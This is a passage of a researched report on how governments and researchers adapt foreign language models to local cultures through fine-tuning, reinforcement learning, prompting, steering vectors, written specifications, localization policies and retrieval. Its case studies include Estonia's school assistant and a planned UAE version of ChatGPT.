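S = 100 × (1 − √(Σ(*a*ᵢ − *r*ᵢ)²) / *d*).

CultureSPA raised the average from 66.2 to 67.3. Better prompts, which included five real survey answers from the country, raised the trained model's average to 69.1. General knowledge did not decline, but the score on school mathematics fell by about one point.

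A one-point gain is small, and the prompt named the country both before and after training. CultureSPA therefore made Llama slightly better at portraying people from each country, which depends mainly on knowledge. Because Llama generated the training answers itself, the method can only draw on what the model had already learned about a country, including errors.

When the team instead trained Llama on answers that had stayed the same whichever country the prompt named, the model fitted a few Western countries better but Asian and African ones considerably worse. Llama's built-in cultural leanings seem to be strongest in those unchanging answers.

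### Tuning on one country helps with others

A French study used even fewer added weights and found larger gains, this time in knowledge. In *Affinage efficace des paramètres pour l'adaptation des grands modèles de langues*, Le Bellier (2026) tuned separate versions of OLMo-7B-Instruct for Spain, Mexico, China, South Korea, Iran and Algeria. The study used multiple-choice questions from BLEnD, such as what preschool children in Spain commonly eat as a snack. Le Bellier split the data by question type, so a model tested on preschool snacks had not been trained on that question for any country.

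Prompt-tuning trains 16 artificial tokens that are placed before every question. They make up only 0.001% of the model's parameters, but they raised accuracy on questions about the target country by 6.4 points for Spain and up to 17.5 for Algeria. Prefix-tuning trains similar additions at every layer, which amount to nearly 1% of the parameters. Its scores are below, alongside the average for models tuned on the other countries.

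| Country tested | Untuned | Tuned on that country | Tuned on one of the other five (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain | 74% | 82% | 78% |
| Mexico | 72% | 80% | 75% |
| China | 68% | 81% | 73% |
| South Korea | 66% | 76% | 71% |
| Iran | 62% | 79% | 68% |
| Algeria | 55% | 74% | 64% |

Tuning a model on one country's data also improved its results for every other country. On average, a model gained about 12 points on its own country and 5 on the rest, so roughly two fifths of the improvement was not specific to that country. With prompt-tuning, however, the average gain on other countries was less than one point, and tuning on Spain, Mexico or South Korea made the model worse on Iran. Results also varied by several points between runs, so single comparisons in the table are less reliable than the overall pattern.

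Questions about Mexican food cannot teach a model many facts about Algeria, so the shared gain must come from something more general, such as learning to answer with a single letter or to use the country named in the question. Le Bellier tested whether learning the answer format was enough by tuning a model on the same questions with the country removed. That model did worse than the untuned one on all six countries, which Le Bellier takes as evidence that learning the format is not enough.

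The control is weaker than it looks because its questions don't name a country. Without one, "What is a common snack for preschool kids?" has no single right answer, so the model was trained on effectively random answers. It scored 28% on new questions of this kind, where guessing would give 25%. Training on multiple-choice science questions, which do have right answers, would be a better test.

The gains specific to each country are harder to explain by format. Some may come from new knowledge, since one question about Algerian food can help with another. But the wrong options in BLEnD are answers from other countries, so a model could also learn to pick whatever sounds most Algerian. To do that on a new type of question, it must already associate certain foods and customs with Algeria. These results are therefore mostly evidence of elicitation, meaning that tuning brought out knowledge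 the model had learned in pretraining. For facts the model never learned, the Swallow results favor continued pretraining.

### Rewarding answers that follow a country's norms

Xu and colleagues trained on answers that a model had written. *CultureRL* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead rewards the model when its answers agree with a country's norms. The team chose 62 World Values Survey questions whose most common answer differs between countries, and turned each country's answer into a statement, such as that work should always come first. They sorted the questions into eight groups, including religion, gender roles and work.

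During training, a small Qwen model writes several answers to a question. The system finds the closest group of norms, and GPT-4o mini compares each answer with the country's statements in that group. Supporting at least one earns +1, contradicting any earns −1, and an evasive or unrelated answer earns 0. The algorithm then compares each reward *r* with the others for the same question,

advantage = (*r* − mean) / standard deviation,

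and makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

The researchers tested nine countries, including Bangladesh, Iraq and Turkey, and also fine-tuned models on example answers for comparison. The first row below shows similarity to each country's survey answers (higher is better), and the second shows distance from its scores on Hofstede's six dimensions (lower is better). Both rows are averages over the nine countries, for models trained on all of them together.

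| Measure | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | CultureRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Values Survey | 72.5 | 79.5 | 82.8 |
| Hofstede's dimensions | 246 | 135 | 118 |

The first result is partly circular because the norms came from the same survey as the test. Hofstede's questionnaire is separate, so halving the distance on it is better evidence that training changed more than the answers it targeted. Ordinary fine-tuning also achieved most of the improvement on both measures. As in the French study, data from other countries seemed to help. Models trained on all nine countries did better on the survey, on average, than those trained on one, although they also saw more data.

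The difference between the methods was more noticeable in free conversation. Zhao and colleagues took 100 questions about values that people had asked chatbots in an earlier study, and had GPT-4o choose between the two models' replies. It chose CultureRL's replies for most countries. When asked whether work is the main part of life, the fine-tuned Turkish model replied that this varies from person to person, although it gave the usual Turkish answer on related survey questions. CultureRL's version stressed the importance of hard work in Turkish culture. A model can evidently learn a country's survey answers without applying them in conversation.

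GPT-4o was given the same survey statements when it judged, so it was bound to favor a model trained to agree with them. It is less clear whether users would share that preference. Another question asked whether someone who had cut off their family completely should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The Iraqi version of CultureRL said it would make sure the family was cared for, while the fine-tuned model listed things to consider. The first reply is closer to the majority view in Iraq, but the second may well be more useful to an Iraqi in that position.

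### Which local data works

Much of the fine-tuning data for smaller languages is machine-translated, which Agarwal and colleagues blamed for the poor results of several Indian models. None of the trials above tested this explanation by training one model on native text and another on translations. Typhoon-S shows that translated tests can hide the value of local data. Using Thai examples during distillation improved scores on tests written in Thai, such as those for conversation, regional knowledge and mixing Thai with English, but slightly lowered scores on mathematics and academic questions translated from English.

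Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, looked for measurable properties of good training data. They collected 9 to 13 datasets each in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, from sources including exams, news, social media and volunteers' writing. They computed ten measures for each dataset, such as vocabulary range and how similar the samples were in meaning, then combined these into three main components per language. They fine-tuned 160 models from three families and tested them on cultural knowledge, values and norms.

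Many correlations were strong, but they varied by model and test. On a test of values in Arabic, for example, Mistral did worse (a correlation of −0.77) after training on datasets that scored higher on the first component, which mostly reflects similarity of meaning. With only nine to 13 datasets and many combinations, some correlations of this size would appear by chance.

The team therefore ran an experiment with Arabic data. From several datasets, they took about 2,000 samples that scored high on a component, 2,000 that scored low and 2,000 at random, and trained models on each set. In all three model families, training on samples with richer and more varied vocabulary worked better than training on random ones. Selecting for the other two components rarely helped and often hurt. The results support training on varied writing, but the experiment covered only Arabic, and the third component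 measures somewhat different things in Chinese and Japanese.

### Preferences from many countries

A developer can also ask people which answers they prefer. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records 8,011 conversations in which 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked with 21 models and rated the replies. CultureRL's open-ended test takes its questions from these conversations. All participants spoke English, and the models date from 2023.

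Preferences varied by region. Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. People in the same country also disagreed. In the American sample, no model had more than a 45% chance of being a participant's favorite when shown with three randomly chosen others. When Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 white Americans choose a model for everyone, other Americans tended to be less satisfied than when a representative 100 chose.

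Meta studied these differences with larger national samples. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India several answers to everyday requests. The answers expressed values from different parts of the World Values Survey map. In every country, preferences centered on balanced answers, but a substantial share of people fell into each quarter of the map. Almost all of the 21 models tested fell into the secular, self-expressive quarter when writing in English, and the models' answers matched only 41% of people's preferences.

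A model learns little about values from preference training when the candidate answers all express the same ones, as the experiments on immigration and abortion showed. For example, if a user writes, "I'm struggling with a loss," and the model produces four secular replies, raters cannot choose one that draws on faith.

Zhang and colleagues tested this by trying to train Llama models toward each end of the two scales. When they used replies that one or more models had generated independently, the trained models' answers beat the original's about half the time, as would be expected if training had no effect. The team then asked a single model to write four replies "that represent diverse values", and training on those raised the win rate to between 70% and 90%. Because the answers were free-form, the result is more relevant to conversation than a survey score. However, the same GPT-4o judge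 labeled the training data and scored the outcome. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models contain knowledge of other values but do not express them by default.

They used this method to collect Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. An Indian developer could use it to train a foreign model on Indian preferences, including in Hindi, without hiring anyone to rate answers. But averaging those preferences would produce a model that takes a middle position, which many Indians in the survey did not prefer.

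## Prompts, personas and internal steering

The cheapest way to adapt a foreign model is to state in the prompt which country it is serving. Tao, Viberg and colleagues proposed this method, which they called cultural prompting, in 2024 after finding a cultural bias in the values that language models express. An operator can add one line to the system prompt and change it for each user, whereas training on a country's average preferences gives every user the same model.

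A cultural prompt usually assigns a persona. *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, a study of mental health advice, quotes one that starts "you are an average human being born in China and living in China". Another method is to write in the local language without naming the country, for example by asking in Chinese how often employees are afraid to contradict their boss. *Implicit bias in digital health* compares this to the well-known effect in survey research of interview language on people's answers. The paper suggests that each language may activate different parts of a model's training data.

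Anthropological prompting, which Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues introduced in 2024, instructs a model to reason about a person's circumstances before answering. A prompt about arranged marriage might tell it to consider the person's religion, income and family, and how insiders and outsiders see the custom.

### Moving models toward Chinese answers

In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) gave Hofstede's 24-question survey to four GPT models and two DeepSeek models, in English and Chinese. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic.) The system prompt described the model as an average person, an average person from the United States or an average person from China. Each model took the survey 20 times in each of the six combinations of language and persona.

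The researchers then added up the differences between a model's scores and a country's on Hofstede's six dimensions. The United States and China are 236 points apart on this measure. A model counted as aligned with a country if it came within 120 points. The table shows each model's distance from China.

| Model | English, no country | English, Chinese persona | Chinese, no country | Chinese, Chinese persona |
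|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 128 | 161 | 228 | 230 |
| GPT-4o | 216 | 115 | 186 | 122 |
| GPT-4.1 | 240 | 161 | 89 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 223 | 164 | 213 | 149 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 299 | 177 | 234 | 243 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 245 | 171 | 196 | 222 |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 came within 120 points of China, the cut-off used. Luther and Brown conclude that the other four models, including both Chinese ones, could not adapt. But the cut-off doesn't show how far each model moved. When prompted in English with a Chinese persona, DeepSeek-V3 moved 122 points closer to China, more than GPT-4o did, but missed the cut-off because it started so far away.

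GPT-5 missed China's scores partly because it overshot them. Hofstede gives China 20 for individualism and 24 for indulgence. With the Chinese persona in English, GPT-5's individualism score fell from 85 to −6 and its indulgence score from 79 to −9.

DeepSeek-V3 gave its most American answers, only 63 points from the United States, when the researchers addressed it in Chinese and told it that it was Chinese. This result is hard to explain, but some of this may be noise because the study used a high randomness setting and only 20 runs per combination. Averaged over the six models, prompting in English with the Chinese persona cut the distance from China by 30%, and prompting in Chinese without a persona cut it by 15%.

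Personas had a much smaller effect on the values that Haslett and colleagues measured. The wording of the questions may explain the difference. Luther and Brown asked many of their questions about "the average person", which invites a model to describe a population, while Haslett and colleagues asked for the model's own ratings.

Newer models are not always easier to steer. GPT-5 stayed farther from China than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did at their closest, and DeepSeek-V3.1 moved less than V3. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) offers some possible reasons. It reports that the values of GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more tightly clustered from one generation to the next. It also reports that step-by-step reasoning made models 10% to 14% less responsive to prompts about economic pressure, social norms and rank, though 13% more responsive to prompts about risk. This could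 apply to GPT-5, which reasons before it answers. Developers also train newer models to behave consistently, which is useful for most purposes but may make it harder for them to adopt a persona.

### Local knowledge that does not surface by default

When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, it answered orange, but it correctly answered green when they asked about pumpkins in Japan. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the local answer only when the country is named. They gave seven models pairs of options, such as an American and a Turkish first name, and asked which was more likely "here". They asked either in the local language without naming a country, or in English after a sentence such as "I live in Turkey".

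Naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points, and by 68 points for one small model in Bengali. The gain was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 22 for the 27-billion-parameter version. Starting the prompt with a single local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, removed much of the gap between prompts that named the country and prompts that didn't. The models evidently had the knowledge, but the language of the question was too weak a cue to bring it out.

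However, explicitly naming the country also made the models' stories more similar to one another, and a judge model rated them as more stereotyped. In this test, the team had models write 30 stories from each of 24 prompts.

### Steering vectors

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, called activations. Researchers can change a model's behavior by adding something to these numbers while it writes. To find what to add, Veselovsky and colleagues ran Gemma 2 9B on questions with the country named and on the same questions without it. If *h* is the list of activations at one layer, the steering vector is

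*v* = (average *h* with the country named) − (average *h* without it).

The subtraction removes most of what the two sets of prompts have in common and leaves a direction that roughly corresponds to "in Turkey". While the model answers a new question, the researchers replace *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength. The prompt itself never mentions Turkey.

When no country was named, the model chose the Turkish option 56% of the time (chance is 50%). Steering raised this to 70%, and naming the country raised it to 91%. For Bangladesh, France, Russia and Turkey, steering produced between a quarter and about three fifths of the gain from naming the country. Steered stories were more varied than those from explicit prompts, and the judge model rated them less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture.

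A vector made only from questions about first names also worked on questions about cities and customs. The average of other countries' vectors helped too, which is puzzling because a mixture of France, Russia and Bangladesh should contain little information about Turkey. The average may have steered the model away from the American option, but that is probably not the whole explanation, since there was a similar improvement when every option came from a different country.

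In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) built their vectors from more specific parts, which they found with a sparse autoencoder. This tool separates activations into thousands of features, many with a recognizable meaning. One feature in Gemma 2 9B responded to olives and olive oil and was common to Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey. The team used 4,334 statements about 22 countries to find each country's typical features, then strengthened those features while the model wrote. Without steering or a named country, 60% of the model's answers had internal patterns closest to those for the United States or the United Kingdom.

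In the best setup, two judge models rated the steered text more faithful to the target culture in 48% of comparisons with text from a prompt that named the country. They preferred the prompted text in 24%, and the rest were ties. Combining steering with naming the country did better still. Results varied by country. For Thailand, the judges preferred the steered text in 19 of 25 comparisons and the prompted text in three. For Egypt, they preferred the steered text in five and the prompted text in 11, and steering did well only when the prompt also named the country.

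This comparison somewhat favors steering. The prompt was only "I am from Egypt" or the equivalent, and a more detailed one might have done better. The team also chose each country's steering strength by looking for one that beat the prompt's score, and no Thais or Egyptians judged the text.

Making a model more consistent across languages can suppress local answers. Han, Agrawal and Briakou (2025), in *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment*, give the example of an emergency number, which should depend on where the user lives. They applied four methods that bring a model's handling of other languages closer to its handling of English, and tested a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on everyday questions from BLEnD with the country's name removed. All four methods improved general knowledge but made local answers worse. One raised general knowledge by 1.9 points and lowered local accuracy by 3.4.

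Han and colleagues found that general knowledge responded best to steering in the model's middle layers and local knowledge in deeper ones. They improved both by steering them separately, although some of the loss in local knowledge remained. Their results suggest that a model can give an Indian user "911" as the emergency number because of how its developer made it multilingual, even if it learned the right number in pretraining.

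Steering requires access to a model's weights. A ministry could steer Gemma or Qwen on its own computers, but not a commercial model available only through the company's servers. The strength of the steering vector also needs some tuning, since too strong a vector can produce caricature or garbled text. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026) tested three strengths on a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that the weakest worked best.

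### Which values a prompt can change

Zhang and colleagues (not the team behind Community Alignment) tried to work out which values a prompt can change and which need training. They asked 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, each in 625 imagined situations, or about 150,000 queries per model. They converted the models' answers, and those of about 95,000 human respondents, into scores on Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, tradition and security.

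To compare a model *m* with a country *n*, they used a distance that covers both the average scores (μ) and how the scores vary (the covariance matrix Σ):

W² = ‖μₘ − μₙ‖² + Tr(Σₘ + Σₙ − 2(Σₘ^½ Σₙ Σₘ^½)^½).

The first term is the gap between the averages, and the second is the difference in spread. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart. Most models were farther than that from even their closest country, and the gap between averages accounted for about 92% of the squared distance. The leading models also clustered tightly. DeepSeek, Kimi K2 and most of the GPT models were closest to the same type of person, someone independent who seeks novelty and power. About 10% of respondents were of this type. This fits other evidence that American and Chinese models share a tilt that is not simply the average American's.

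Individual people can also fall outside the range of country averages, because an average hides unusual people. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.61 from the global average, not much more than the average distance between people (0.53), although Gemini 2.5 Pro was 1.51 away. The scores also depend on which values each question is taken to measure, which the team used five language models to determine. All five linked a question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, which is not an obvious reading.

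The team then arranged four methods in order of cost: a prompt, step-by-step reasoning, fine-tuning (SFT or DPO) and continued pretraining. A method was enough if it moved a value by at least a set amount, which was based on typical differences between countries. They tested ten values on each of only two small models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 7B, for a total of 20 cases. They assigned each case to a method, then checked the assignments on a separate dataset.

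| Method | Cases assigned to it | Cases where it was the cheapest that worked in the check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12 | 17 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 2 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning | 5 | 2 |
| Continued pretraining | 1 | 1 (by default) |

Another of the paper's tables gives slightly different counts, with 13 cases under prompts and four under fine-tuning. The paper also assigned some values to fine-tuning because training moved them much farther than a prompt did, even though the prompt had moved them a good deal. In the check, a prompt was enough for four of the five values assigned to fine-tuning.

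Zhang and colleagues assigned only one case to continued pretraining, which was tradition in the Qwen model. They did so because no lighter method had passed, and they report no results from trying continued pretraining. Fine-tuning came close, shifting tradition by 0.227, and the later check accepted a shift of 0.215 for conformity. So the study does not establish that any value needs continued pretraining. Even if one did, a developer could give a foreign model that training.

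Tradition may still be difficult to change through prompting. Prompts failed to move it enough in either model, in either test, and many governments want their models to respect it. The study also measured only how far a value moved, not whether the model ended up closer to any particular country. For example, a prompt that increases the importance Qwen's answers give to power does not necessarily bring them closer to Indian values.

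### From a persona to an assistant

A ministry usually wants its assistant to give citizens good advice rather than impersonate an average citizen, since most citizens differ from the average. A model that gives the expected survey answers may not reflect them in its advice, as CultureRL's fine-tuned baseline showed.

In the mental health study, models prompted in English judged the same case of depression as more severe, and were more likely to recommend a therapist, than when prompted in Chinese. This matches earlier findings about people. Personas also affected the assessments, but the effect depended on the model. The more culturally typical answer isn't clearly the better one here. A depressed person in Chengdu may need a therapist whatever people there think of therapy, and a bilingual user might not expect the advice to change with the language.

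Survey scores also may not accurately show what a prompt has changed. *Faithful or evasive?*, a study of how Chinese and American models translate political texts, repeats a warning that a scale designed for people may measure something different in a model.

These experiments used single questions or short pieces of writing, so they also don't show whether the effects last through long conversations. An instruction at the start of a conversation may lose influence as more text accumulates, and the model may return to its defaults. A steering vector might stay effective for longer because researchers add it to every new token, but that also needs testing.

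Sahu and colleagues make the more basic objection that prompting and steering can only help a model use knowledge it already has. The model has that knowledge for pumpkins in Japan but probably not for the Ho people's *hari ba*, and a persona cannot supply a recipe that was never in the training text.

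## Specifications and localized versions of foreign models

A ministry that wants more control than a one-line persona gives can write a specification of how an assistant should behave in the situations citizens will bring to it. AI companies already use such documents, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. If this approach also works for a country's rules, a government could adapt a foreign model with fairly little training, or none.

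### From a document to behavior

A specification affects a model only after someone turns it into training data, tests or a prompt. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation", written mainly for people to read. OpenAI uses different training methods for different kinds of rules.

Anthropic published one method, constitutional AI, in 2022. The model answers a request, criticizes its answer against a written principle and revises the answer. Developers use the revised answers for supervised fine-tuning. The model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that follows the principle better, and developers use those choices instead of human judgments in the next stage of training.

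Suppose a Gulf education ministry writes this clause: "During Ramadan, do not assume that a daytime event should include food, and do not assume that the user is fasting." If a teacher asks for help planning a parents' meeting that month, an assistant without the clause might suggest coffee and pastries at eleven. To train the model to follow the clause, staff could write a few hundred requests about meetings, sports days and exam timetables, with answers that move the refreshments to after sunset or ask what the guests would prefer. A judge model could then use the clause to pick the better of two new answers. For reinforcement learning, a rubric might give a point for taking Ramadan into account and subtract one for guessing the teacher's religion. If the ministry cannot train the model, it can put the clause in the system prompt.

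OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not fully follow the Spec. Training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach behavior that conflicts with it, and training never covers every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons, then behave differently on unfamiliar requests. The ministry should therefore test its clause on requests unlike the training examples, such as a diabetic student asking when to take medication during the fast.

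### What OpenAI lets a country change

When OpenAI (2025) launched its OpenAI for Countries program, it offered governments a ChatGPT for their citizens, "localized in their language and for their culture". OpenAI's localization policy, published on February 6, 2026, allows a localized model to use local languages and accents, respect local laws and reflect cultural norms and values. In ChatGPT itself, localization may change the language or tone of an answer but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented".

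OpenAI applies limits it calls red-line principles to every deployment, including those for governments. It will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. It also rules out using them for manipulation, for targeted or large-scale exclusion, or for eroding participation in civic processes, and it commits to protecting users' privacy.

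Within those limits, what a country can change depends on who gives the instruction. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec gives every rule a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override "root" rules with a prompt, and only OpenAI can set "system" rules. Developer instructions rank next (developers are the organizations that build services on the model), followed by user instructions and then guidelines that the model may set aside when the context calls for it. The Ramadan clause would fit easily at the developer level.

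A clause about defamation is harder to accommodate. Suppose a country forbids accusing an official of corruption, even truthfully, and a user asks about a well-documented bribery case. OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will tell the user in each affected response what type of information the law made it leave out, and why, without revealing the information. It also promises that ChatGPT will identify anything it adds.

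But OpenAI makes these promises only for products it offers directly to consumers. It encourages organizations with ChatGPT subscriptions and outside developers to follow the same principles, but does not require them to. Developers can also explicitly change the model's point of view, within safety limits. A ministry running its own service could therefore tell the model to argue for official policy without telling users, unless this counted as manipulation or broke OpenAI's usage policies. A government needs some of this freedom to make a model fit its culture, but could also use it to censor.

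The Model Spec says localization should not override binding principles "except as it relates to legal compliance", and this exception applies even to consumer products. The February policy states the rule without the exception and relies on disclosure instead. It is unclear how OpenAI would act if a country's law also banned the disclosure.

### Estonia's school assistant

Estonia has made the most use of OpenAI's localization. Its AI Leap program gives upper secondary students an app based on ChatGPT Edu, the version for educational institutions. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the pilot year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 students, on a budget of €4 million that also paid for teacher training and research.

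OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu built the app to make students think before it helps them. When a student asks for an essay about Greek gods, the app first asks what the essay is for and whether the student is short of time. Estonian educational psychologists wrote 19 criteria for good tutoring, such as asking students to explain their reasoning and reassuring them that confusion is part of learning. The program continually tests the app against these criteria and adjusts it when it falls short. The app replies only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

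Most of the adaptation the partners have described is done through prompts. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a version with "prompts customized to Estonia teaching and culture". In GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*, Ivo Visak, who heads the foundation behind AI Leap, says that students use AI tools almost like diaries, so the safety rules need local versions. A student in trouble should be told about the 112 emergency line and Estonian youth services, not 911. BharatGen's Rishi Bal gave this kind of mistake as a reason for India to build its own model, but Estonia is addressing it with instructions to an American model.

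The Estonian case is good evidence that a small country can make a foreign assistant follow its educational rules, but weaker evidence that it can make the assistant fit its culture. A Finnish or Chilean school could adopt most of the tutoring criteria that Apolitical describes, and an emergency number is a fact rather than a cultural norm. None of these rules specifies how the app should discuss topics such as the Soviet occupation or Estonia's Russian-speaking minority.

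Students have also used the app less than its national coverage might suggest. By March 2026, about two months after its release, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used it each week. The program has expanded across general and vocational education, according to a November 2026 notice in Eurydice's *Estonia AI Leap initiative enhance learning and teaching*.

### The version for the United Arab Emirates

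On the day OpenAI published its localization policy, Semafor reported that the company was working with G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government. It would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content, though the details were still under discussion. One unnamed person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

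OpenAI planned to make this version by post-training an existing model, because retraining one would cost too much. A person familiar with the technique told Semafor that small adjustments can help a model make better use of dialect samples already in its pretraining data. Le Bellier's results for Algeria and Iran are consistent with this.

Emiratis would still have the global ChatGPT, with notices where local law prohibits content. In Semafor's hypothetical example, a user who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting LGBTQ+ content might see a message that the request violates the law. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT itself a royalist slant, it would break its rule about the balance of facts. A separate version for officials might not break it, since the rule covers only consumer products.

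The partnership has since grown, but the announcements have been about other things. On November 2, 2026, Abu Dhabi organizations signed four agreements with OpenAI covering government, energy and investment. G42's subsidiary Inception42 also agreed to work with OpenAI for five years on bringing its models to government, business and education, according to Gulf News' *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). Neither the announcement nor Stanciuc's *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (2026) mentions a ChatGPT with an Emirati political outlook. OpenAI and G42 may have dropped the idea or delivered it quietly, or they may still be working on it.

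One of the November agreements does put government-written rules into an OpenAI system. Abu Dhabi is converting some of its regulations into a form that AI can read, so that the system can help officials check applications for permits and certificates. Officials already use it for food imports. They can trace each assessment to the rule behind it, and they make the final decision. The model can do this work without Emirati values, as long as it has the text of the regulation and can apply it. The same is true of many other tasks that public offices might give an assistant.

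### Principles from the American public and from Switzerland

The public can help a company or government write a model's rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, invited roughly 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The researchers kept the principles with broad support, merged duplicates and reworded them for training. Only about half of the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, and the public version put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality.

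Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias on BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, but the two gave similar answers to questions about political opinions. Rewriting half a constitution can evidently leave much of a model's outlook unchanged. That may be because most of the public's principles, such as being impartial, were much more general than a Ramadan clause and did not address particular political questions. The experiment shows that a company can train a model on principles from the public, but because it involved only Americans, it does not show that the method can make a model fit another country.

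Switzerland's Apertus, released in 2025, is unusual in combining domestic pretraining with a written charter. Two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing center pretrained the model from scratch and wrote the charter, which draws on Swiss traditions such as neutrality and consensus-building. During post-training, another language model scored Apertus's possible answers to contested questions by how well they followed the charter, and the team trained Apertus on the scores.

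The Swiss team thus did not rely on domestic pretraining alone to give the model Swiss values. A team could apply the same charter to a foreign base model such as Gemma or Qwen, but it is not known whether the result would reflect Swiss values as well.

### Who controls the rules

Written rules are much easier to inspect and correct than a pretraining corpus. A parliament or newspaper can read and debate a clause on marriage, whereas nobody can read trillions of tokens to find out what a model would learn from them about marriage. If a clause turns out badly, a ministry can rewrite the system prompt the same afternoon. A government can also build on existing specifications, since OpenAI has put its Model Spec in the public domain, and Sarvam AI has drawn on foreign laboratories' specifications for its own.

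The foreign company still has the final say over its model. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and the company collects public feedback, but its staff approve the final text and no ministry has a vote. OpenAI could also replace the model underneath a localized service, and the same prompt might work differently on the new one. The US government has influence too. Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI works with Washington, which has export-control powers, to determine where its technology can be deployed.

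These are serious reasons not to depend on a closed foreign model, but a government can avoid that dependence without pretraining its own. It can download an open-weight model, train it on its own specification and keep the result, and neither the original developer nor the US government can change its rules afterward. The resulting model would be somewhat less capable, since the best open models are a few months behind the best closed ones, and it would inherit some of the base model's leanings.

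The lack of outside tests is a bigger problem for this route. OpenAI has published evaluation prompts and scenarios for checking its models against the Model Spec, but these test whether a model follows OpenAI's rules, not whether an Estonian or Emirati would find its answers fitting. The University of Tartu is running a randomized trial of the Estonian app with Stanford and OpenAI, which will measure learning, motivation and study habits. AI Leap also publishes an independent risk analysis by the university's Centre for Ethics, which examines school culture and the role of technology partners as well as the app. The analysis is useful, but it comes from the university that helped build the app, and it describes possible risks rather than measuring fit.

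Results from other countries are no more informative on this point. In a May 2026 update on its education program, OpenAI (2026) reports that more than a million students in Jordan have used an AI assistant called Siraj and that nine in ten educators surveyed in Kazakhstan find ChatGPT Edu useful for work. People can find an assistant useful even if its views seem foreign to them. In a better test, local people who had no part in writing the rules would judge answers from the localized and ordinary versions without knowing which was which. Most national models lack such tests too, so we should be uncertain about both routes.

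Localization can also give a government a capable censorship tool that it could not have built itself. OpenAI's red lines and notices offer some protection, but mostly in the consumer product, and the company has a commercial interest in keeping governments as customers. Semafor points out that users can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, or switch to an open model on their own devices. Neither workaround is much help to a civil servant or student who has to use the official version.

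Domestic pretraining would not solve this, since a government that controls its own model can censor it without a foreign company's consent, as China's rules show. A foreign supplier can at least refuse, and critics can hold it to a published policy. This protection would be stronger if governments had to publish their local clauses and if OpenAI required its notices in government and school versions too. Citizens could then distinguish rules that reflect their customs from those that protect their rulers.

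## Retrieval from local documents

Retrieval adds passages from a document collection to the prompt, so unlike a persona, it can give a model facts that were never in its training text. If this works well enough, a foreign model could answer questions about a country it learned little about in training, and a government would have less reason to pretrain its own model for cultural knowledge.

### From a question to a passage

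Suppose a district in Rwanda requires heirs to register inherited farmland within 90 days, but allows 180 days for heirs who live abroad. A woman in Brussels inherits a field in the district and asks a government AI assistant, in Kinyarwanda, how long she has to register it.

Before she can get an answer, the operator's staff have to build the collection by converting each document to plain text and splitting it into passages of a few paragraphs. If the district published the rule only as a scanned page, the software that reads scans may garble it. The split may also separate the rule from its exception, leaving the 90 days in one passage and the 180 in the next.

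A program called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the question. Most systems compare a question vector *q* with a passage vector *d* by the cosine of the angle between them:

sim(*q*, *d*) = (*q* · *d*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*d*‖).

Real vectors have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the calculation. If the question's vector is (0.6, 0.8), the district rule's is (0.8, 0.6) and a land tax page's is (1, 0), the question's similarity is 0.96 to the rule and 0.6 to the tax page, so the system retrieves the rule.

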